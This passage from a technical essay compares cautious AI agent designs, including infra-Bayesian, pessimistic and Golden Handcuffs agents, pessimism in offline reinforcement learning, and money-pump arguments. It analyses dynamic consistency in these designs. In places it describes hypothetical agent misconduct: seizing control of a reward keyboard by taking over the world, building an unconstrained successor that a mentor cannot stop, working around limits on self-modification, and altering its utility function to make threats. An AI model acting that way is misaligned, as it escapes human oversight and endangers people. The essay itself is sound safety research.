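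Choosing a policy by how good it looks before any observation is the central idea of updateless decision theory, which some researchers favour for agents that others can predict. In a standard example called counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a coin and asks the agent for money if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent a much larger sum, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, even a Bayesian with one prior wants to be an agent that pays, but after heads it sees no reason to pay. The infra-Bayesian agent pays because $\Psi$ depends on its policy. Only the constant for paying includes the prize it would have won on tails.

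The constants are only as accurate as the agent's beliefs about what would have happened elsewhere. At the end of the last section, the agent entered a room and found that someone had replaced its options with a sure 0.3 and a bet that wins with probability $t$. If only room A has changed, taking the bet there is sensible, because the original gamble in room B hedges it. If both rooms have changed in the same way, the sure 0.3 is better because there is no hedge, but an agent that keeps using the old constants will still take the bet.

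### The first implementation

In May 2026, Aryal and colleagues published the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent. A full infradistribution contains infinitely many pairs, but only its corner points can determine a worst case, so the agent stores only those. Each update maps straight lines to straight lines, so it creates no new corners. When the agent has a single pair, it behaves exactly like a Bayesian, which they confirmed in four simple environments.

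The main experiment uses two levers, or arms. One gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. In a safe world, the arms have no other effects. In a risky world, the arm that gives the reward more often is also a trap that occasionally subtracts 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which arm gives the reward more often, but none to whether the world is safe or risky.

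Aryal and colleagues compared an infra-Bayesian agent with two kinds of Bayesian agent. A greedy agent always takes the action with the highest expected reward. A Thompson-sampling agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probabilities, and acts as if that hypothesis were true. Regret is how much less expected reward an agent gets than one that knows the true world.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Its prior for "risky" | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile |
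|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

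In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent does as well as a greedy Bayesian with the right prior and far better than one that is almost sure the world is safe. A Bayesian can get the same protection without an accurate prior. The figures are consistent with runs of 100 pulls in which each pull of the trap has a 1% chance of catastrophe. In such runs, a Bayesian that knew which arm gave rewards more often would avoid the trap if it put the chance of a risky world above about 4%.

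In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret is 39.6, about 100 times that of the greedy Bayesian. Each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 to the regret, so a regret of 39.6 means the agent pulled that arm 99 times out of 100. It learns which arm gives the higher reward, then avoids that arm because it might be the trap. The worse arm behaves the same way in both kinds of world, so the agent never finds out that the better arm was safe.

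Another experiment removes learning. The first arm gives a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown process picks new values at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4, and would not switch no matter how often the first arm had rewarded it. A Bayesian with a uniform prior would make the same choice. The Bayesian agents that did worse each started certain of one extreme pair of probabilities.

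The program handles only stateless problems, in which the agent faces the same choice every round whatever it did before. These problems involve no plans like the one for the two rooms, so they don't test dynamic consistency over several steps. Aryal and colleagues also did not include a maxmin agent that updates prior by prior, so their results can't show what the constants add. They say that work on multi-step problems has begun.

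### Objections and replies

The theory first appeared on online forums, where one commenter asked why the agent should defer to its past self. In the coin game, suppose that saying "heads" after heads earns 0.1 instead of 0 in the second environment. Once the coin has landed heads, "heads" has a worst case of 0.1 and "tails" a worst case of 0, yet the update still recommends "tails". Kosoy replied that one could object to Bayes' rule in the same way, since nothing forces an agent to tie its present beliefs to its earlier ones. The rule describes what an agent must do if its earlier self could enforce its wishes. This reply explains the rule's purpose, but it won't persuade someone who thinks that only the remaining possibilities matter.

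Another reader doubted that consistency is worthwhile for an agent with limited computing power, especially one that sometimes has to rebuild its model of the world. The reader suggested limiting the loss from inconsistency instead of forbidding inconsistency altogether. Kosoy saw no need for a weaker requirement when the theory already meets the stronger one, but expected practical algorithms to use simpler updates. Kosoy also suspected that a rule that keeps only the current state would lose little in problems where the agent can always get back to any situation. If that is right, many agents could do without the constants, though the two rooms show that the loss can be substantial when the agent cannot go back.

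Several readers worried that worst-case reasoning would make the agent paranoid. One imagined it destroying energy sources so that no hostile force could use them. Appel answered that the agent averages over hypotheses and assumes the worst only within each one. Suppose destroying the energy sources would lower the agent's utility by 0.5 in a normal world and raise it by 0.5 in a hostile one. The agent will leave them alone as long as it thinks the normal world is more likely. A hypothesis on which disaster is certain whatever the agent does has no effect on its choices. Appel's answer depends on the agent having a sensible prior over hypotheses, and choosing one requires the kind of judgment that sets of priors were supposed to make less important.

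Another objection resembles Siniscalchi's complaint about beliefs that depend on missed payoffs. A set of priors is correct if it contains the truth. It is less clear what fact could make a particular collection of weights and constants correct, and the collection seems only to rationalise the agent's behaviour. Kosoy's answer was to read it as a guarantee that varies with the truth. In room A, the updated set guarantees at least $f$'s expected payoff plus $0.8 - t$, whatever $t$ is. This gives the constants a clear meaning, but the guarantee applies to the value of the whole plan on a shifted scale. If $t$ is 0.2, the agent in room A will still win only one time in five.

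A mathematician who spent three months studying the theory concluded in 2023 that it had many definitions and few results, and that it did not address traps, which are mistakes an agent can't undo. Kosoy agrees that traps are a separate problem. The theory's learning guarantees apply most clearly in environments without traps. By contrast, Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent uses worst-case planning to avoid traps, but assumes that the true world is among its models.

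## Pessimistic agents proposed for AI safety

Cohen and Hutter presented a pessimistic agent, designed to avoid disasters that its designers cannot describe in advance, at a conference on learning theory in July 2020. They prove results about its long-run behavior but do not ask whether it keeps to its plans. Their definitions are exact enough to answer that question, and the same test applies to later designs that are cautious in other ways.

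### Cohen and Hutter's agent

The agent starts with a countable set of world models. Each model gives the probability of the next observation and reward after any history, so it can describe a world in which no situation ever recurs. The agent gives every model some prior probability and updates by Bayes' rule. At each step, it does the following:

1. It ranks the models by their current probability and takes them from the top until their total exceeds $\beta$, a number between 0 and 1 such as 0.95.
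2. It finds the policy with the highest pessimistic value, which is the lowest expected discounted reward across those models.
3. It decides whether to let a mentor choose the action. The mentor may be a human or a policy known to be safe. The agent draws a world model and a model of the mentor at random, according to their current probabilities, and works out what the mentor would earn in that world. It defers if this exceeds its own pessimistic value by more than a random margin, or if its pessimistic value is zero.
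4. If it does not defer, it takes the first action of the policy it found.

The main safety theorem concerns any event $E$ that has not happened yet, such as a catastrophe. Cohen and Hutter pair the true world with a twin that behaves identically until $E$ happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. No evidence can separate the two before $E$, so the ratio of their probabilities, $c_E$, stays fixed. If $\beta$ is high enough, the twin stays in the agent's set, and any action that causes $E$ has a pessimistic value of zero. The agent then prefers any action with a positive value, and if there is none it asks the mentor. The probability that it never causes $E$ for the first time is at least

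$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)},$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the prior probability of the true world. If $w(\mu)$ is 0.1 and $c_E$ is 0.01, a guarantee of 99% requires a $\beta$ of 0.99999.

Two further theorems show that, with probability 1, the agent's expected reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's and its chance of asking for help falls to zero. Neither theorem bounds how long this takes. The agent can also do better than its mentor. If the mentor tosses a coin between an action with reward 1 and one with reward 1/2, the agent ends up choosing the better action more than half the time, however high $\beta$ is.

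All these results assume that the true world is among the agent's models. The performance theorems also assume that the mentor's policy is among its mentor models and that true rewards always exceed some positive amount. The safety theorem requires the agent's models to be complex enough to detect $E$.

An online summary of Cohen and Hutter's design contains a less formal argument. An agent running on a computer in Oxford might be unsure whether its reward depends on its operators' satisfaction or only on which keys someone presses on a certain keyboard. If only the keys matter, the agent would get more reward by taking over the world and controlling the keyboard. A pessimistic agent also considers the model in which satisfaction matters, where a takeover would bring little reward. According to the summary, nobody could run the agent as defined, and a $\beta$ high enough for safety might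 keep it from ever becoming much better than a human.

### A new minimum at every step

The definition of the policy settles whether the agent can reverse its plans. At time $t$, after the history $h_{<t}$, the agent computes

$$\pi_t = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}_t} V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t}),$$

where $\mathcal{M}_t$ is its current set of models and $V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t})$ is the expected future reward of policy $\pi$ in model $\nu$, given that history. It uses $\pi_t$ for one action and then solves the problem again. Because each value is conditional on the history, rewards on branches the agent did not reach no longer count. The agent therefore applies the maxmin rule afresh after updating each model separately. It is also a naive planner, since it values each policy as though it would follow it to the end.

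The two-room reversal follows directly, although Cohen and Hutter do not discuss it. Suppose the agent has two models, $t = 0.2$ and $t = 0.8$, each with probability one half. With $\beta = 0.95$, both are in its set. To keep rewards positive, as the theorems require, let the gamble give a reward of $t$ at every step in room A and $1-t$ in room B. The coin is fair under both models, so the result of the toss changes neither their probabilities nor the set. Before the toss, the agent plans to gamble in both rooms, but once it is in either room, it plays safe.

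The reversal also affects when the agent asks for help. Suppose the agent knows that the mentor always gambles, and draws its random margin uniformly between 0 and 2, as Cohen and Hutter suggest. Before the toss, the mentor's policy is worth the same as the agent's own plan under both models, so the agent does not defer. In room A, the agent's pessimistic value is 0.4. If the agent draws the model with $t = 0.8$, under which the mentor would earn 0.8, it defers whenever the margin is below 0.4. Overall, it has a 10% chance of asking for help, although it learned nothing about the gamble from the toss.

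Cohen and Hutter's appendix gives an algorithm that is meant to approximate this agent, but it takes a separate minimum at every future step of the plan, which amounts to using the rectangular hull of the current set. In the two rooms, the algorithm plays safe as planned. It would also accept the sure 0.45 to stay out, which the agent as defined would refuse. More precise computation would not remove this difference, so the algorithm and the definition describe different agents.

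### Models that enter and leave the set

Evidence can also change which models the agent considers. This causes reversals even when there is no hedging and the initial set of models is rectangular.

Suppose the agent has a good model, in which a gamble pays 0.8, and a bad one, in which it pays 0.2. The safe option pays 0.4. Before choosing, the agent may see a warning, which has probability 1/2 under the bad model and 1/4 under the good one. With $\beta = 0.95$, its plan depends on whether the bad model's prior probability is above or below 5%:

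| Prior probability of the bad model | Plan at the start | After a warning | After no warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | Gamble either way | Bad model rises to 7.7% and enters the set; play safe | Gamble |
| 6% | Play safe either way | Play safe | Bad model falls to 4.1% and leaves the set; gamble |

In the 4% case, the agent plans as though the bad model did not exist, and a warning then makes it more cautious than planned. In the 6% case, the absence of a warning makes it less cautious than planned. In both cases, it ends up gambling only if there is no warning, which is a sensible response to the evidence. The agent's mistake is to plan with its current set of models when it could have worked out how the set would change.

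Kovach's threshold rule and Cohen and Hutter's agent both discard unlikely models, but the agent can later bring them back. The algorithm in the appendix has the same weakness because its planning stage holds the current set of models fixed.

Cohen and Hutter prove a lemma that limits how long such reversals can last. With probability 1, the predictions of all the models in the set eventually match the true world for the policy the agent actually follows, though they may still differ for actions it never takes. If the two rooms recur with the same $t$, an agent that always plays safe learns about the gamble only when the mentor takes it. Enough demonstrations will reveal $t$ and end the reversals. The lemma does not limit reversals if the agent faces the rooms only once.

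### An adversary that trains the world model

Cohen later proposed a more practical form of pessimism in *Safety cases for Pessimism*. An adversary learns a world model that makes the agent's rewards as low as possible while fitting the agent's observations so far only slightly worse than the best available model does. The agent trains inside this model, acts in the real world and collects more data, and then the cycle repeats. Allowing a worse fit makes the agent more pessimistic.

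The sketch uses lying as an example. Designers can provide training data in which every lie earns the minimum reward. The most likely explanation may be that only lies humans can detect earn the minimum, but the adversary can choose a model in which all lies do. The agent can try subtle lies inside that model and learn that they earn the minimum too. Cohen offers this as a template for a safety argument and relies on the 2020 theorems for formal support. Those theorems apply to the idealised agent and do not show that a trained adversary will find the worst model.

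Whether this agent would keep its plans depends on how flexible the adversary's model is and when the adversary retrains, neither of which the sketch specifies. If the data include no gambles in either room, every $t$ from 0.2 to 0.8 fits equally well.

If the adversary must use one $t$ for both rooms and keep it fixed, its best choice is a least favourable prior, with $t$ between 0.4 and 0.6, and the agent can gamble in both rooms as planned. However, training might not converge to this outcome. If the adversary chooses $t = 0.2$, the agent learns to gamble only in room B. The adversary then switches to $t = 0.8$, the agent learns to gamble only in room A, and the cycle can continue.

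If the adversary retrains once the agent is in room A, rewards in room B no longer affect its choice. It chooses 0.2 and the agent plays safe, which is the original reversal. If the adversary can give each room its own $t$, it makes the gamble bad in both rooms from the start. The agent then plays safe consistently, as it would with the rectangular hull. A penalty on complicated models might prevent this by favoring a single shared $t$, so a setting meant to limit pessimism could also bring back the reversal.

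*Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents a related system that adapts the world model and the policy together. It is trained with Stackelberg dynamics, in which one side moves first and allows for the other's response. This could help with the chasing, but it would not stop a reversal if the system were retrained in room A.

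Cohen acknowledges that the agent cannot act if the adversary can find a plausible way for every action to end badly. Cohen suggests making the agent pessimistic only about selected questions, such as whether it is lying, and neutral about the rest.

### Golden Handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) proposes a cautious agent that maximises expected reward under a single prior, rather than taking a minimum over models. The agent is a version of AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent that considers every computable environment and gives simpler ones more weight. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the prior allows for a reward as low as $-L$, where $L$ is a large number. An agent used to good rewards is therefore cautious about anything new, because it has little to gain and a great deal to lose.

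If the agent thinks there is a probability $p$ that it will receive $-L$ forever from now on, its expected value is at most

$$1 - (L+1)\,p.$$

A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected value is $-1$ or less. With $L = 999$, a probability of 0.002 is enough to trigger this. A mentor also takes over at random times, less and less often, so that the agent can learn from the mentor.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that unfamiliar events create this kind of doubt. The prior includes programs that match everything the agent has seen but give a reward of $-L$ forever once some simple event $E$ occurs. If $L$ is at least $2^{K(E)+C}$, where $K(E)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises $E$ and $C$ is a constant, then only a mentor can cause $E$ for the first time. Each extra bit needed to describe the event doubles the required $L$. They also prove that the agent performs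 about as well as its best mentor on all but a vanishing share of steps. Like Cohen and Hutter, they assume that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses.

The part of the agent that maximises reward is an ordinary Bayesian with a constant discount factor, so it keeps its plans, although none of their theorems proves this. Suppose it estimates that the two-room gamble yields a reward of 0.5 on average, and that an untried gamble has a 0.001 chance of leading to $-999$. The gamble is then worth about −0.5, both before the toss and in either room, so the agent plans to play safe and does so. If experience rules out the disaster, the gamble is worth 0.5 at both times and the agent takes it.

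This agent achieves consistency by giving up ambiguity aversion. As with multiplier preferences, its caution comes from how it weighs bad outcomes, and it cannot have both of Ellsberg's preferences.

The mentors complicate the verdict, because the reward-maximising part of the agent plans as though it will never hand control to one. It might start a project that yields reward only if finished, and then lose control halfway through. It is naive about who will carry out its plan, though its preferences have not reversed. Under the schedule in the performance theorem, a new period of mentoring starts with probability $t^{-1/3}$ at step $t$ and lasts $\ln t/(6(1-\gamma))$ steps, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The interruptions become rare, but so slowly that with $\gamma = 0.99$, mentors would be in control about 70% of the time around the millionth step and about a quarter of the time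 around the billionth.

Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that nobody can compute the agent exactly and that it avoids beneficial new events as well as harmful ones. It might also build a successor without the handcuffs, which a mentor could be unable to stop.

### Penalties in offline reinforcement learning

Pessimism is already common in offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns a policy from a fixed dataset without being able to try new actions. Without pessimism, the system tends to choose actions whose value it has overestimated because the data contain few examples of them. A pessimistic system ranks actions by a cautious estimate, such as the bottom of a confidence interval. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), a pessimistic system can perform about as well as any policy that the data cover well, even if the data cover other policies badly.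 Steier (2026) notes in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that if the data don't cover what the target policy would do, no method can reliably improve on existing behaviour without further assumptions.

Many of these systems subtract a penalty from the reward for each poorly known state and action:

$$Q(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\, U(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big].$$

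Here $\hat r$ is the estimated reward, $U$ measures uncertainty and $\lambda$ sets the degree of pessimism. In *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, the penalty grows with uncertainty in familiar regions and takes its maximum value everywhere else. The paper bounds the loss from pessimism by twice the best policy's expected total penalty.

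Once training has fixed the penalties, the system faces an ordinary Markov decision process with lower rewards, so its plans are consistent. In the two rooms, suppose the gamble has an estimated value of 0.5 and an uncertainty of 0.3, the distance from 0.5 to either end of the interval. With $\lambda = 1$, the gamble is worth 0.2 in each room after the penalty, so the system plans to play safe and does. With $\lambda = 0.25$, it is worth 0.425, so the system plans to gamble and does. Like an agent with a rectangular set, the system never counts one room as a hedge for the other.

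*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) proves that a group of methods that only consider actions found in the data solve a robust Markov decision process if they converge. The models in this process agree with the data wherever there are any. For every other state and action, they allow any reward within the possible range and then send the agent to a state with no way out. These rewards can vary independently across states and actions, so the set of models is $(s,a)$-rectangular. The paper also derives a looser connection for explicit penalties, in which the worst case at each step is roughly the average future value minus a multiple of its variance. The system subtracts this variance one step at a time, whereas subtracting the variance of a whole plan can cause reversals.

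Other methods use an adversary much like Cohen's. *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026) describes a training objective with one term that lowers the value of unfamiliar regions and another that fits the data. In the version Ni and colleagues present, the adversary's average error over the dataset must stay below a limit. This one limit links all the states and actions in the data, so the set of models the adversary can choose from is not rectangular there. The average gives no weight to actions missing from the data, so the limit does not constrain how badly the adversary can make each of them turn out.

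If the data include no gambles, the system acts on the hull and is consistent. If they include gambles in both rooms, it can hedge, and it may reverse its plan if it solves the problem again with the full budget after the toss. Most of these systems avoid the reversal because they train a policy once and then follow it, but systems that replan from each new state lack this protection.

A rectangular penalty can be more cautious than the evidence requires. *Linear Mixture Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proves this for models built from shared components. In its illustration, the plausible models form a line segment, but the smallest standard rectangular set that covers them is a whole region around it. Pessimism is also not always better than other responses to limited data. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*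 (2025) connects pessimism to uncertainty aversion in economics, but reports that in simple one-step problems, greedy, optimistic and pessimistic methods are all optimal in the worst case, and each can perform best in particular instances.

Ni and colleagues illustrate the drawback of pessimism with two slot machines. The data cover only one, which pays out half the time. A system with a large enough penalty plays that machine forever, even if the other is much better. A Bayesian system tries the unfamiliar machine first and then keeps whichever pays more. It earns slightly less than the penalized system if the new machine is bad and much more if it is good.

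The full Bayesian system, NEUBAY, averages over 100 learned models and remembers what it has seen. It uses one model throughout each simulated run, whereas many earlier systems switch models at every step. In principle, an agent that maximises this average is as consistent as any other Bayesian agent. On simulated walking tasks, NEUBAY scored 80.1 on average, against 83.6 for the best pessimistic method. In mazes with rare rewards, it scored 28.8, against 64.9 for the best rival method that also learns a world model. It set new records on 7 of 33 datasets and did best where the data were poor or moderately varied. A mild penalty hardly changed its walking score, but the heaviest penalty cut it to 57.4.

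### Caution that follows the evidence

The designs above fix their degree of pessimism in advance. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, models an agent that becomes more cautious when its models explain the evidence badly. It values an action $a$ at

$$\sum_q \mu(q) \min_p \Big( \mathbb{E}_p[u(a,y)] + \frac{1}{\lambda} R(p\,\|\,q_a) \Big),$$

where $y$ is the outcome, $\mu(q)$ is the probability of model $q$, $q_a$ is its prediction for action $a$, and $R$ is relative entropy. A larger $\lambda$ means more caution. The agent updates $\mu$ by Bayes' rule and sets $\lambda$ in proportion to how much worse, per observation, its best model fits the data than the best model in a wider class.

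This helps an agent whose models are all wrong. In one of Lanzani's examples, a coin lands heads 60% of the time, but a Bayesian agent considers only two possibilities, 90% and 40%. It settles on 40% because that fits better, so it bets on tails and loses an average of 0.2 per round, when it could lose nothing by not betting. Lanzani proves that, under certain conditions, an agent with the adjustable rule does almost as well as its safe option whatever the truth is, and almost as well as possible if one of its models is nearly right.

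The same rule can keep the agent from ever settling on an action. Suppose it faces only room A, repeatedly, and has a single model, in which the gamble pays 1 or nothing with even odds. The gamble really wins 70% of the time. While the agent plays safe, its model predicts every outcome correctly, so $\lambda$ falls and the agent starts to gamble. It then wins more often than the model predicted, and $\lambda$ rises because it depends only on how wrong the model is, even when the error is in the agent's favor. Once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.82, the gamble is worth less than the safe payoff of 0.4, and the agent plays safe again. By Lanzani's formula, if $\lambda$ is 20 times the average misfit, the only share of rounds the agent can keep gambling in over the long run is about one half. Its average payoff is then 0.55, instead of the 0.7 it would get by always gambling.

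Lanzani uses the mechanism to explain cycles in monetary policy. A central bank's model overlooks that aggressive policy makes inflation more variable. Cautious policy produces the results the model predicts, so the bank grows confident in the model and becomes aggressive. The model's predictions then fail, and the bank returns to cautious policy. Lanzani proves that the bank cannot settle permanently on either policy if its concern about the model responds strongly enough to such failures.

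These cycles are not themselves dynamic inconsistency, because Lanzani's agent chooses one action at a time and makes no plans. If it made a plan using its current $\lambda$, it could later abandon that plan when $\lambda$ changed, much as Cohen and Hutter's agent does when a model enters its set. Lanzani assumes dynamic consistency only for bets on which model is right, and uses that assumption to justify the Bayesian updating of $\mu$. He argues that the agent has little reason to break the cycle, because it cannot predict the switches exactly and usually ends up almost indifferent between the actions it alternates between. His argument applies to separate choices with immediate payoffs, but an agent halfway through a long project could lose much more by switching.

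## Whether inconsistency undermines a cautious design

Cohen and Hutter's agent can abandon its own plans, and so can some systems that train against an adversary. An argument that this defeats the purpose of pessimism has four steps:

1. A worst-case planner will meet problems in which it reverses its plans.
2. The reversals cost it something or let others exploit it.
3. A capable agent will foresee this and respond by binding itself, avoiding information or changing its decision rule.
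4. These responses weaken the caution that the design was meant to secure.

Each step holds only under certain conditions, and a design is in trouble only if it meets all of them.

### How general the reversals are

Elga and Gustafsson (2026) prove in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* that almost any agent that dislikes ambiguity can face a reversal. Suppose an agent would rather bet that a fair coin landed heads than that extraterrestrial life exists, and would also rather bet that it landed tails than that no such life exists. Now suppose the agent will learn whether the two answers match, meaning either heads and life, or tails and no life.

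If the answers match, the bets on heads and on life pay the same, and so do the bets on tails and on no life. If they don't match, heads pays the same as no life, and tails the same as life. There are then two possibilities:

- After hearing "no match", the agent finds the bet on life at least as good as the bet on heads. It started out preferring heads, but it will find life at least as good whatever it hears.
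- After hearing "no match", it prefers heads to life. It must then also prefer no life to tails, because those bets now pay the same as heads and life. It started out preferring tails to no life, but it will find no life at least as good whatever it hears.

For a maxmin agent that puts the probability of life between 0.2 and 0.8, this is another form of the two-room example. The news lowers the worst case of the bet on heads from 0.5 to 0.2, the same as that of the bet on life.

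The proof assumes that the agent can rank all its options before and after the news, and that it satisfies consequentialism. It doesn't apply to agents that update according to their plan, because they violate consequentialism. An agent with the rectangular hull satisfies consequentialism, but the hull lowers the value of the bet on heads to 0.2 from the start, so the agent never has the preference that the news would reverse. But a hull prevents reversals only for the news it was computed for. Wherever the agent still prefers clear odds to unclear ones in this way, some other piece of news would reverse that preference.

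The theorem shows that such news is possible, but the agent may never hear it. Someone could announce whether the answers match only if they knew whether there is extraterrestrial life. Reversals also become rarer as the set of priors narrows, as in the two-room example. They may be rare for a system that does routine work with a narrow set of models, but some are likely for a system that acts for long periods among people who choose what to tell it.

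### Two bets that guarantee five dollars

Reversals matter more if they cost the agent something. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argued that agents with sets of priors can lose money even when they learn nothing between choices. Someone offers an agent two bets on tomorrow's weather, one straight after the other, and the agent knows in advance that both are coming:

| | Rain | No rain |
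|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −10 | 15 |
| Bet B | 15 | −10 |
| Both bets | 5 | 5 |

Suppose the agent puts the probability of rain anywhere from 10% to 80%. The worst-case expected value of bet A is −5 dollars, at 80%, and that of bet B is −7.5 dollars, at 10%. An agent that judges each bet separately refuses both and gives up the certain 5 dollars it would gain by taking both. An agent with a single probability never refuses both, because it takes bet A if rain is less than 60% likely and bet B if rain is more than 40% likely. Elga concluded that perfectly rational agents have precise probabilities, and counted Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin rule among those that wrongly permit refusing both bets.

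Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, withdrew the charge against rules that maximise the lowest expected utility. A maxmin agent that looks ahead and adds up its bets reasons as follows:

1. If it has taken bet A, taking bet B as well raises its worst case from −5 to 5, so it will take bet B.
2. If it has refused bet A, bet B has a worst case of −7.5, so it will refuse that too and get nothing.
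3. Taking bet A therefore leads to 5 dollars and refusing it leads to nothing, so the agent takes both bets.

The agent has to both foresee bet B and judge it together with bet A. If it foresaw bet B but judged the two bets separately, it would still refuse both. *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch-Book Arguments* argues more generally that others can exploit a logically and mathematically competent agent only if its decision-making is disunified. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also replies that Elga has not established his case.

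If the agent hears of bet B only after refusing bet A, it refuses B too and ends up with nothing. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, would not count this as a sign of irrationality, because a fair test requires the agent to know the whole set-up in advance. An engineer might still mind, since an agent with a single probability takes at least one of the bets even if it doesn't know about B in advance.

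### Money pumps that use new information

A money pump is a series of offers that leads an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free. In Gustafsson's opening example, a job candidate prefers contract C to A, B to C and A to B. A dean charges 20 dollars for each exchange, and after three exchanges the candidate has the original contract back and 60 dollars less. A maxmin agent has no such cycle of preferences, because at any one time it gives each option a single value. Gustafsson also uses money pumps to defend other axioms of expected utility theory, but those axioms concern gambles whose outcomes have definite probabilities, and a maxmin agent ranks such gambles as an expected-utility agent does.

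The forum post *The Ellsberg paradox and money pumps* claims that nobody can money-pump an ambiguity-averse agent. This is right for a maxmin agent that plans all its trades together and learns nothing between them. But Elga and Gustafsson's pump works because the agent learns something partway through.

If the two-room agent already holds the gamble, its willingness to pay for ignorance exposes it to a money pump. It can pay a small fee to keep the gamble without learning which room it is in. If it doesn't pay, it will learn the room and can then exchange the gamble for the safe option. A sophisticated planner foresees that it would make the exchange, so it pays the fee. If it had refused every offer, it would have kept the gamble without paying, so it ends up with less whichever room it is in. This is a counterexample to Al-Najjar and Weinstein's view that looking ahead saves an agent from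 choosing something worse in every possible case. Siniscalchi's defence of commitment still applies, since the agent could not have relied on itself to refuse the exchange.

A naive planner can lose much more. Suppose it starts with the safe option, worth 0.4. A trader charges it just under 0.1 to exchange this for the gamble, which it values at 0.5. Once it enters either room, the gamble's worst case is 0.2, so it will pay almost another 0.2 to get the safe option back. After both payments, it has little more than 0.1. The trader doesn't need to know $t$ or which room the agent is in, and takes no risk, because the agent returns the gamble before it resolves.

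Elga and Gustafsson conclude that if vulnerability to money pumps is a sign of irrationality, then ambiguity aversion is irrational. They acknowledge that a full argument would also have to show that agents without ambiguity aversion are safe from money pumps, and would have to answer the many objections to judging rationality this way. *There are no coherence theorems* goes further and denies that any theorem shows that agents must either maximise expected utility or risk pursuing dominated strategies.

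A designer can leave that dispute open and ask how large the losses are likely to be. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, argues that they are often small. An exploiter has to know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them and have the means to do so. Even then, it may be easier to take the agent's money through fraud or better information, and consistent preferences protect against neither. This is a good reason not to worry much about the trader. But inconsistency can also cause losses without an adversary, as when the agent in the two rooms gets 0.4 instead of 0.5.

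### Whether the agent would alter itself

*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) gives an early argument that capable systems will remove their own inconsistencies. Markets and evolution select only against weaknesses that competitors are already exploiting, but a system that can examine and rewrite its own code will consider every possible weakness and remove them all if doing so doesn't take too many resources. In the limit, Omohundro expects such a system to behave like an expected-utility maximiser.

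The argument only partly covers worst-case planners. Omohundro's main example of an irrationality is a circular preference, which a maxmin agent doesn't have. A maxmin agent would also judge any change to itself by its present rule. Before the coin toss in the two rooms, it can compare possible successors by the worst case of what each would do:

| Successor | What it does | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
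| No change | Plays safe in both rooms | 0.4 |
| Uses the rectangular hull | Plays safe in both rooms | 0.4 |
| Follows the original plan | Gambles in both rooms | 0.5 |
| Maximises expected utility with $t = 0.5$ | Gambles in both rooms | 0.5 |
| Maximises expected utility with $t = 0.7$ | Gambles only in A | 0.3 |

An agent that foresees it will reverse its plan therefore has a reason to change, but it doesn't have to become an expected-utility maximiser. A successor that keeps to the original plan does just as well, and an expected-utility maximiser with the wrong single prior does worse than the unchanged agent.

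Either of the two best successors meets the original standard of caution on the problem the agent planned for. The risk, as with updating by the plan, is in choices the agent did not foresee. For example, if the agent had become an expected-utility maximiser with $t = 0.5$, it would prefer an unhedged bet on $t$ to a sure 0.45, even though the bet's worst case is 0.2.

A naive planner, such as Cohen and Hutter's agent, has no incentive to make itself consistent, even though naive planners lose the most to traders.

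Bales doubts that even sophisticated systems will modify themselves to avoid exploitation, partly because the effort could go into something more useful, such as a better understanding of financial markets. A repaired successor might also use resources for things its predecessor did not want. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, any repair has to give up one of those preferences. A worst-case planner does not have to give up any of the preferences it holds before the toss, because they don't conflict and a successor can carry them out exactly.

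An agent can refuse information without access to its own code, so restrictions on self-modification would not prevent it from doing so. Omohundro also expects capable systems to try to work around such restrictions.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) suggest another motive for self-alteration. An advanced AI might change its utility function to make credible promises and threats or to resist blackmail. Those changes work only if other agents can at least partly observe them, but the agent in the two rooms would gain from binding itself even if no other agent observed it.

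### Designs that rely on asking a human

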